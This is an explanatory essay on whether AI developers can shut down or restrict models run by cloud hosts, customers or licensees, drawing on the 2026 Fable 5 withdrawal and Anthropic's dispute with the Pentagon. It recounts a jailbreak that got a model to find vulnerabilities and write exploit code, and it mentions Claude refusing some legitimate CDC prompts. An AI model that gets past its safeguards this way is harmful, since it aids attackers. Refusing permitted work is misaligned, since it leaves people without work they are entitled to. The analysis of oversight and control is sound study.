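# Whether an AI developer can still shut down or restrict a model that others can run elsewhere

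## The right to stop a model and the power to stop it

Companies that develop large AI models usually keep the right to withdraw a model from service or limit how people use it, and they set this out in contracts, company rules and usage policies. But the developer is often not the only organisation that can run the model. A cloud company may host it, a customer may have installed it on its own machines, a business partner may hold a licence to the technology, and in some cases anyone can download a copy. The model may then keep running after the developer orders it shut down. Whether that happens depends on technical facts about where the model runs and on what each party stands to lose.

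### What it takes to run a model

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe weights as the parameters that let the model turn an input into an output. Although the weights are very expensive to produce through training, copying them costs almost nothing, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

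The need for computing power limits who can run the largest models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that publishing a model's weights does not by itself spread its abilities widely, because running it at scale takes specialised computing, usually in central clusters, that most actors cannot afford. The barrier is lower for small models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that models that run on consumer hardware can now have abilities that once required a cloud data centre.

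Developers let others use their models in several ways, which differ mainly in where the weights end up. Under hosted access, people use the model over a network, through an app or a programming interface, while the developer or its cloud partner keeps the weights. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued for this arrangement on safety grounds, because a cloud service gives the developer more scope to control use and prevent tampering than software on the user's own hardware does. A developer that hosts its model can monitor and rate-limit use, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*), none of which it can do with a downloaded copy.

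In a customer-run deployment, the model runs on systems that the customer or its contractor controls. The contract still binds the customer, but the customer's administrators decide what runs on the machines. The developer has even less control over an open-weight model, because anyone may download the weights, usually under a licence. Bengio and colleagues describe such releases as irreversible. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but a determined person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

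Even hosted access can involve a second party, since the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it to users. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on a model while it runs, and found commercial technology already in production for fifteen of them. That finding holds only if the company serving the model cooperates and the user has at most moderate skill and resources. None of the twenty was adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

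### Shutdown and restriction

A shutdown ends all use of a model, by everyone or by a named group. A restriction limits who may use the model, or for what, while it stays in service. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes both. A developer can restrict a model by blocking particular users, admitting only approved ones, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs, reducing how much text the model can handle at once, or forbidding high-stakes applications. It can shut a model down by taking it off the market, cutting power to the machines, destroying the model, or barring its return until an independent review approves it. The paper classes blocking a group as a restriction, though for that group it is as complete as a shutdown.

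A shutdown can be temporary. On 12 June, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Access was back by 1 July, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

Restrictions are usually easier to obey than shutdowns but harder to police. Any use after a full shutdown is a breach, but to enforce a ban on one kind of use, such as those at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer has to know who the customer is and what the customer is doing. O'Brien and colleagues say the whole toolkit is for models to which the developer, or another company upstream of the user, still controls access. They consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for openly released models.

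### Formal and effective authority

Economists have studied this gap between right and power inside firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A plainer name for real authority is effective authority, meaning the power to make a decision take effect.

In their model a boss and a subordinate choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at first. The boss investigates and learns the payoffs with probability *E*; the subordinate does the same with probability *e*. A boss who knows the payoffs picks her own favourite. A boss who does not know them approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since a blind choice could be worse. Her expected payoff is

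*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is her profit from her favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is what the investigating costs her. Suppose *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9. The boss then makes the choice in 20% of cases and the subordinate in 72% (0.8 × 0.9), while in the remaining 8% neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. She could overrule him every time. Her formal authority is complete, and her effective authority covers a fifth of the decisions.

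In Aghion and Tirole's firm, the gap between right and power comes from ignorance. An AI developer may know that it wants a model switched off but have no access to the machine running it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly put to military use although the licence forbade it. Meta had the right to forbid this use, but the licence gave it little practical means of preventing it.

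Aghion and Tirole also leave out the possibility of quitting, because in their basic model the boss's decisions never leave the subordinate worse off than doing nothing. They add that quitting becomes relevant once the boss's preferred project can seriously harm the subordinate. An order to stop using a valuable model is that kind of decision, so analysing it requires a theory of what people do when they can leave.

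### Outside options

A party's outside option is the best thing it can do if it does not go along with the other side. *Outside Options* (Muthoo, 2009) gives the example of an academic economist who bargains over pay with one university while holding a fixed offer from another.

The idea belongs to bargaining theory, which began with the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). If the two sides fail to agree, they get payoffs *q*₁ and *q*₂, called the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over those payoffs, (*u*₁ − *q*₁)(*u*₂ − *q*₂), where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their payoffs from the deal. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected this formula to an exchange of offers and counter-offers in which either impatience or the risk of a breakdown pushes the two sides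 to settle.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show that an outside option usually improves a party's deal only when it is worth more than what the party would get by staying. Two equally patient people dividing 100 will settle at about 50 each. If one of them has an outside offer worth 30, the split stays the same, because nobody leaves 50 for 30. If the offer is worth 70, that person gets 70 and the other gets 30. In the laboratory test reported in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), this prediction performed well against the conventional one, which treats the outside option as the disagreement point, so that every improvement in it wins the party a better deal.

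The disagreement point still matters during a dispute. In a wage dispute, as Binmore and colleagues point out, it should be what each side earns during the strike. In a dispute over a model, the equivalent is whether the model keeps running until the dispute is settled. If it does, delay favours the party that wants to keep using it.

An outside option is what a party could get elsewhere, and a good one can win the party softer terms even if it is never used. A party can disobey without having such an option. It can also protest without one. A customer that complains loudly but complies may change the developer's mind, but it has not improved what it could get elsewhere. During the board crisis of November 2023, OpenAI's staff had an outside option as well as a protest, since Microsoft was offering them jobs. A threat to leave gives a party no leverage if leaving would hurt that party, because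 the other side can dismiss the threat as what Binmore and colleagues call "mere bombast".

### When a party will obey

These ideas fit into one inequality. A party whose cooperation the developer needs will obey an order only if

*V* − *c* ≥ *O* − *s*

*V* is what the party gets from the relationship on present terms, *c* is what it would lose by obeying the order, *O* is the value of its outside option, and *s* is what it would lose by switching to that option, including penalties. The left side is the net value to the party of obeying, and the right side is the net value of refusing.

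Switching costs can be large even when no contract imposes them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes companies that have built their products around features unique to one provider's model and rely on analytics and developer tools that the provider bundles with it. Damages for breach of contract, or the loss of future business with the developer, also add to the switching cost *s*.

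Suppose, using invented figures, that two companies each get a benefit of 100 from a model, and that an order would reduce it to 40. One company is a partner with a licensed copy, which it could keep running on its own with some loss of quality. The other is a customer with no copy, whose only alternative is a rival developer's model.

| | Partner with a licensed copy | Customer with only a rival model |
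|---|---|---|
| Value on present terms, *V* | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of the order, *c* | 60 | 60 |
| Left after obeying, *V* − *c* | 40 | 40 |
| Outside option, *O* | 80 | 35 |
| Switching cost, *s* | 10 | 5 |
| Left after refusing, *O* − *s* | 70 | 30 |
| Decision | Defies | Obeys |

The condition can be rearranged to give the highest cost each company would accept from an order, *V* − *O* + *s*, which is 30 for the partner and 70 for the customer. Herbert Simon, whose 1951 definition of authority Aghion and Tirole quote in a footnote, held that a worker accepts a boss's choices only inside an "area of acceptance". The inequality marks the edge of that area, and it also means that effective authority comes in degrees. The developer can impose a modest filter on its licensed partner but not a ban that would cost the partner 60.

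By the same arithmetic, the partner would comply if contract penalties raised its *s* from 10 to 40. It would also comply if the cost of the order fell from 60 to 30, for example because the developer had arranged fallback systems in advance for customers who depend on the model, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. The developer could also have kept *O* low from the start by never handing over a copy.

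A full shutdown is a harder case because obeying it takes away everything the model was worth, so *c* is 100. The customer with a rival model will switch to the rival and so stop using the withdrawn model, as the developer ordered. The developer may still be unhappy if it wanted the activity itself to end, for example because it thought the work too dangerous for any model. The licensed partner, by contrast, keeps using the model that the developer meant to stop.

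None of this applies to a developer that holds the only copy of a model on machines it controls. It can shut the model down without anyone's consent, even if its users value the model at 100 and have no alternative. The prospect of losing their business afterwards may make the developer hesitate, but it doesn't remove the developer's power to act.

### The argument that the authority is nominal

A sceptic about developers' control can put the case in four premises.

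1. A shutdown works only if use of the model stops.
2. Other parties can continue to use it by some route.
3. Continuing costs them less than complying.
4. The developer foresees this, and softens or withholds the order.

Therefore the developer's authority to shut the model down is nominal.

How much the first premise requires depends on what the shutdown is for. A few hobbyists with copies hardly matter if the aim is to stop a faulty model from giving bad advice to millions of people, but if the fear is that one malicious user will design a pathogen, a single surviving copy may defeat the purpose.

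The second and third premises must be true of the same party. Organisations that hold a copy but would suffer badly for misusing it are easy to find, as are organisations that would gladly carry on but have no copy to run, but neither kind supports the conclusion. In the worked example, the licensed partner satisfies both premises because it loses 30 by continuing alone (from 100 down to 70) and 60 by complying.

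Evidence for the fourth premise is easy to misread because developers have other reasons not to shut down or restrict a model. O'Brien and colleagues list damage to reputation, lost revenue, legal exposure and the fear that customers will move to a less cautious competitor. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either, and they worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are built into a lot of other software. These reasons could apply even to a developer that had sole possession of the weights. A developer's decision not to order a shutdown or restriction therefore supports the argument only if there is reason to think the developer expected others to defy the order.

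### Four questions for each route

The argument may hold for one kind of counterparty and fail for another, so each route has to be tested separately, using the same four questions. The first is whether the other party holds a working copy. If it doesn't, its only alternatives are to use another model or go without. This is why O'Brien and colleagues say developers should take particular care with partners who have access to the weights.

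If whoever is running the model has a licence that survives the developer's decision to withdraw it, *s* no longer includes penalties for continued use. Without such a licence, continued use is a breach, and a court may be able to stop it even if the developer cannot.

A company that has the weights still needs suitable chips to run the model. It also needs engineers who understand the model, or the model may keep running for a while and then fall behind.

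Like the uninformed party in Aghion and Tirole's model, the developer may not know about a breach. Toh and Jain note that people who download a model can alter it and pass it on without the developer ever finding out, and Ansari's list of possible adversaries includes a company that lies about which model it is running. Secrecy weakens every penalty in the contract. If the developer has a one-in-five chance of discovering a breach, a penalty of 50 adds only 10 to *s*.

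## Models served through cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own the data centres and chips on which many of Anthropic's Claude models run, and they also sell those models to their own customers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The weights stay closed to customers, but to withdraw a model, a developer has to get it withdrawn at each of these companies as well as on its own services.

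### Who runs the servers

The three services are Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. In each, the customer sends requests over the network from its existing cloud account and pays through its cloud bill. The services differ in how the host and the developer divide the work of running the model.

Amazon runs the models offered on Bedrock, a service of its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It deploys outside developers' models inside AWS, in a dedicated account for each developer. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the developers cannot get into those accounts, which keeps customers' prompts private from them. As a result, Anthropic also appears unable to shut down its models on Bedrock without asking Amazon.

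Amazon also limits its own engineers' access. HKU SPACE's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a repost of an AWS text, describes a system for running models in which no AWS operator can sign in to the machines and only signed, verified software can run. That should make it hard for one employee to interfere with a model or steal it. It doesn't stop Amazon as a company from doing so, since Amazon presumably decides what software to approve.

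When Anthropic's model Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, AWS (2026) told customers they could use it through Amazon Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS handles billing and log-in, so Anthropic can presumably cut off that platform's users itself.

Microsoft's arrangement is harder to classify. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, processes the requests, while Anthropic is the "data processor" and guarantees the level of service. These roles establish who is responsible to the customer for its data and for outages, but not who can switch the model off.

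### What the terms cover

AWS's *Data retention* explains that some models are available only to customers who let Amazon pass their prompts and the model's answers to the developer. For other models, Amazon keeps the data itself. Under one arrangement, described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon will hold all traffic for up to 30 days, scan it automatically for abuse, and share none of it with the developer.

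A developer can also set rules for a model that still apply when another company serves it. AWS (2026) announced in September 2026 that Anthropic had made Claude Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", a category with extra policies on data retention, safety review and access wherever the model is offered. Anthropic's ability to tell whether customers follow such policies depends on who sees their prompts. When Amazon keeps the prompts, Anthropic relies on Amazon to notice forbidden uses.

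The contract clauses that would govern Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude from a cloud service are not public. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026, and Rijo (2026) reviews them in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. They include financing agreements with Amazon and Google and a chip lease, but no contract under which a cloud company resells Claude. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed.

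Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a host must remove a model when the developer asks, how quickly it must do so, how much notice customers get, or who compensates them. They also cannot tell whether the host may keep serving the model while the two companies argue about removing it. This last term could matter most, since delay favours whichever side wants the model to keep running.

### The withdrawal of 12 June 2026

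The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best evidence of what happens in practice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Microsoft offered Fable 5 through Foundry and its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, from launch.

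The trouble began when Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs most of what followed. IsDown's *Outage in Amazon AI* (2026) preserves the notice Amazon posted for its customers.

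| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon calls administration officials about the jailbreak | Axios |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, without success | Axios, from an official |
| 1 pm | The government telephones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios, from an Anthropic source |
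| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control order | Anthropic |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | IsDown |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |

The time of Amazon's notice is slightly uncertain because it is stamped 01:26 on 13 June with no time zone. If the stamp is in universal time, that was 9:26 pm on 12 June in Washington, and the withdrawal took a little over four and a half hours from the arrival of the order and nine from the telephone call.

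*How a warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of the hours before the order. The White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had heard nothing of a national-security threat before it got the 90-minute deadline. In both accounts, Anthropic did not want to withdraw the model and complied only when legally ordered to.

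That order, from the Commerce Department, restricted access for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It took effect at once, and Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore shut down both models for all customers, including Americans, whom the government had not told it to cut off.

Amazon's notice covered all users in all regions, and Amazon told customers that every other model, including Claude Opus 4.8, still worked. Google and Microsoft had also stopped offering the two newest models, since Anthropic promised on 30 June to "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry". A day earlier, Microsoft had announced that Claude in Foundry was generally available while those two models were still missing, and Virtualization Review remarked on the awkward timing. The speed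 of the withdrawal is best documented for Amazon, because the 10 pm time reported by Axios does not distinguish between hosts.

Neither Anthropic's two statements nor Axios' account mentions a government or customer-run copy that stayed in use. The models were three days old, so there had been little time to install one. A copy on a classified network used only by American citizens would have been an exception to Anthropic's withdrawal but would not have breached an order about foreign nationals.

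Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. By the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its promises, which included reporting security risks and working with the government on how it releases future models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to the three clouds soon afterwards.

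### How much the June withdrawal proves

Anthropic and three rival cloud companies withdrew a closed model from users worldwide in a single evening. Each host had the chips to keep running the model, and at least Amazon was running it in accounts that Anthropic could not access, but there is no sign that any of them continued to serve it. Whatever the contracts say, it is practically possible to withdraw a model quickly from several hosts.

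The hosts' compliance is much weaker evidence of the developer's authority over them. A host that kept serving Fable 5 to foreign customers would have been supplying a model that the US government had just put under export control, which is far more serious than a contract dispute with Anthropic. The hosts also lost little by complying, since they gave up one product line for eighteen days and kept selling every other Claude model. In the earlier inequality, the cost of the order, *c*, was small and the penalty for refusing, *s*, was enormous. Almost any host would have complied, even one whose contract gave Anthropic no right to withdraw anything.

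The decision also wasn't really Anthropic's. The company argued against it that afternoon and kept arguing after it had complied. It called the affair "a misunderstanding" and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. In later tests, Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. If those findings are right, Anthropic had a reason to resist that had nothing to do with its hosts. The sceptic's fourth premise is that developers hold back because they expect others to defy them, but nothing in the June record suggests that Anthropic was worried about defiance.

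### If a host objected

Suppose instead that Anthropic found a serious flaw in Fable 5 and decided to withdraw it, but Amazon thought the danger was exaggerated. Without a government order, Amazon would face only whatever penalties the contract provides and the damage to future business if it refused. It would have a working copy, suitable chips, staff who already ran the service and customers asking for it. Anthropic could shut down the model on its own apps and platforms, but it would need Amazon's agreement or a court order to remove it from Bedrock.

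Even so, I would not expect open defiance over a single model to be common, and some invented figures show why.

Suppose a host earns 100 from reselling a developer's models, including 20 from the model in dispute. It keeps 80 if it stops selling that model when the developer asks. If it refuses, it keeps the 20 but risks losing the rest, because the developer can stop supplying its other models. The 20 would also shrink as newer models came out. For example, AWS was selling Fable 5.1 by September, three months after Fable 5. The host would therefore earn more by complying, even without a court order.

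The result changes if the developer wants to withdraw all its models at once, for example because it has concluded that the whole line is unsafe. The host would then keep most of the 100 by refusing, at least for a while, and nothing by obeying. The developer has no future supply to withhold, so it can enforce the order only through the contract and the courts.

Cutting off a host would also be expensive for Anthropic. According to the prospectus figures, the cloud marketplaces brought it about $7.8 billion in six months. A host might reasonably doubt that Anthropic would give up the part of that revenue that comes through the host to win a dispute over one model.

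A host that disagreed would probably stall before it refused. It could ask for a notice period for its customers, dispute the evidence of danger, or propose to phase the model out over several weeks. Such a delay would do little harm if the developer were retiring an old model, but it could defeat the purpose of an urgent shutdown. If the host's own engineers kept using the model after public sales had stopped, that would be even harder to deal with, because the developer might never find out.

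### The host's own leverage

Hosts can also press for a withdrawal that the developer doesn't want. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about Fable 5. Amazon has not confirmed the call. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Nolan found it unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the government's request.

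Axios reported that at least five other companies also made calls on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Amazon's warning was therefore one cause among several, though by Anthropic's account the order came after the government learned of the report. Amazon could have removed Fable 5 from Bedrock on its own, but only the government could make Anthropic withdraw it everywhere.

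Amazon's motives are hard to infer because it has several relationships with Anthropic. EconoTimes reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026. It booked a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. As an investor and a reseller, Amazon stood to lose from the withdrawal. But Anthropic's prospectus lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as competitors, so Amazon could also have gained. Amazon also sells cloud services to governments, and a concern about security would also explain the call.

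Google had the same mix of roles, but some of its executives joined more than a hundred technology and security executives in a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

The hosts' shareholdings give them little formal say in Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. The hosts have more influence over the company through the computing power they supply. Anthropic has promised each of the three a minimum amount of spending, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The terms below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

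| Host | Minimum spending | Period | Terms if Anthropic wants to spend less or leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the shortfall; it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for Microsoft's breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

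Anthropic's own customers have made no such promises. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A long shutdown of an important model would therefore reduce Anthropic's income but not its largest bills, which gives the company a reason to hesitate before ordering one, even if every host would obey.

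If Amazon refused to take down a model, Anthropic's leverage would depend largely on whether the refusal counted as a material breach of their spending agreement. A material breach could release Anthropic from the rest of its $110 billion commitment, which would give Amazon a strong reason to comply. Otherwise, Anthropic could be paying Amazon billions of dollars a year while Amazon ran the model against Anthropic's wishes.

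Cloud companies also depend on Anthropic. Sean calculates that Anthropic's commitment equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion in contracted future business that AWS reported at the end of September. Anthropic has also spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, which an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* describes as deliberate. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement, which is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic could therefore leave, but SpaceX could also pressure Anthropic by threatening to cancel.

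A developer that spreads its work across several suppliers depends less on any one of them. But if a new supplier also runs the model for its own customers, as Amazon does on Bedrock, the developer also needs that company's cooperation to shut the model down.

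## Models running on a customer's own systems

When a customer runs its own copy of a model, the developer has no service to switch off. The best public evidence of what control the developer keeps comes from *Anthropic v. Department of War*, a lawsuit that grew out of a dispute over how the US military may use Claude. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon.)

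### Technical and contractual limits

Anthropic limits what people do with its commercial models in three ways, according to Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It trains Claude to behave in some ways and not others, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy.

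Anthropic has much less control over its models on the Pentagon's systems. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" that copy. Judge Lin called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit".

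A technical limit works even if the customer objects, but a contractual limit works only if the customer complies, or if the developer discovers a breach and persuades a court to act. Anthropic would probably learn of a breach on a classified network only if someone there told it.

Training gives the developer some control over a model on a customer's own systems, because the model keeps its training wherever it runs. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the general commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Training can therefore hinder a customer that has its own copy, but the developer can't make that training stricter after delivery, and the customer can test the model before accepting it.

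Most of these technical findings rest on a declaration by Anthropic's own head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The government offered nothing to contradict him, and its change of position in court is stronger evidence than his declaration. On 17 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that the company might well shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

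### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

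Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave partly technical reasons for the refusal. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that, if used for surveillance, it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also thought existing surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

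On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This extended the dispute to all suppliers, because a company that signed such a clause could no longer set stricter limits than the law does.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised those concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs,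 to get Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and wrote that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two or three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by early September.

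Negotiations hadn't quite ended. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on its shared AI service. The administration gave the Pentagon six months, a rough sign of how much harder it expected the switch to be there.

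Judge Lin blocked the President's order and one version of the designation on 26 March. Hegseth had issued a second version under another law. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend it on 8 April, so it stayed in force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the limited financial harm to one company against having courts manage the military's supply of AI in wartime. In her August order, Judge Lin still referred to the version of Anthropic's tools "currently in use".

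### Keeping the copy, then leaving

The Pentagon had two outside options. It could keep running its copy of Claude without any delay, or it could switch to a rival's model, which would become attractive only after the military had adapted its systems.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon without limits and 70 with Anthropic's two limits. The difference of 30 includes the Pentagon's dislike of letting a supplier set terms at all. If it ignores the limits, it risks a penalty of 50, but the chance of discovery is one in ten, so the expected penalty is only 5. Anthropic sends new models only if the Pentagon accepts the limits, so a copy used without them loses 5 in value each month as better models appear elsewhere. A rival's model is worth 85, minus 40 if the Pentagon switches immediately or 5 if it switches after six months of preparation.

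| Pentagon's choice | Value in March | Value in September |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the two limits and get new models | 70 | 70 |
| Ignore the limits and keep the old copy | 95 | 65 |
| Move to a rival | 45 | 80 |

In the compliance condition, *V* − *c* is 70 throughout, while the best value of *O* − *s* is 95 in March and 80 in September, so the Pentagon never does best by complying. If Anthropic could switch the copy off, the option in the middle row would disappear. The Pentagon would then accept the limits in March, because 70 is more than 45, but leave by September. In this example, an off switch secures compliance only until the customer can replace the model.

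There is no evidence that the Pentagon ignored the limits. It spent months trying to get them removed from the contract, probably because its officials did not think they could disregard them. A government department has lawyers who read its contracts, and the contractors that run Claude for it have their own agreements with Anthropic to protect. An employee might also disclose a violation. The one-in-ten figure probably understates how much such promises restrain a large institution, though they would do little against a customer that had already decided to cheat.

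If the sceptic's argument in the first section is right, a developer will also soften a restriction when it expects the other party to defy it. Anthropic softened its terms a good deal under pressure, but it kept two restrictions that it could not technically enforce. It later estimated that the full set of government measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The government's case

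Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo, and some of them are stronger than its claim about a remote shutdown. If a model stops working during an operation planned around it, people may die, and suing the supplier for breach of contract can't undo that. A military therefore has good reason to avoid any supplier that might interfere, even if the chance is small.

Michael also wrote that one incident raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court connected this to Palantir, a defence software company, and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been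 a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Judge Lin found no sign that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it. Still, an official who heard about the executive's question could reasonably have wondered what the company would do next time.

The lack of an off switch is reassuring only about the copy already installed, because the Pentagon will want later models and Anthropic trains all of them. Government lawyers argued that the company could secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a new model before handing it over. Testing might miss that, because testers can try only a sample of the situations in which a model will be used. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental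 black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

There is also a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on weapons or surveillance, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's managers. Amodei accepted in his public refusal that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to a military planner it would sound like having to ask a supplier's permission during a battle.

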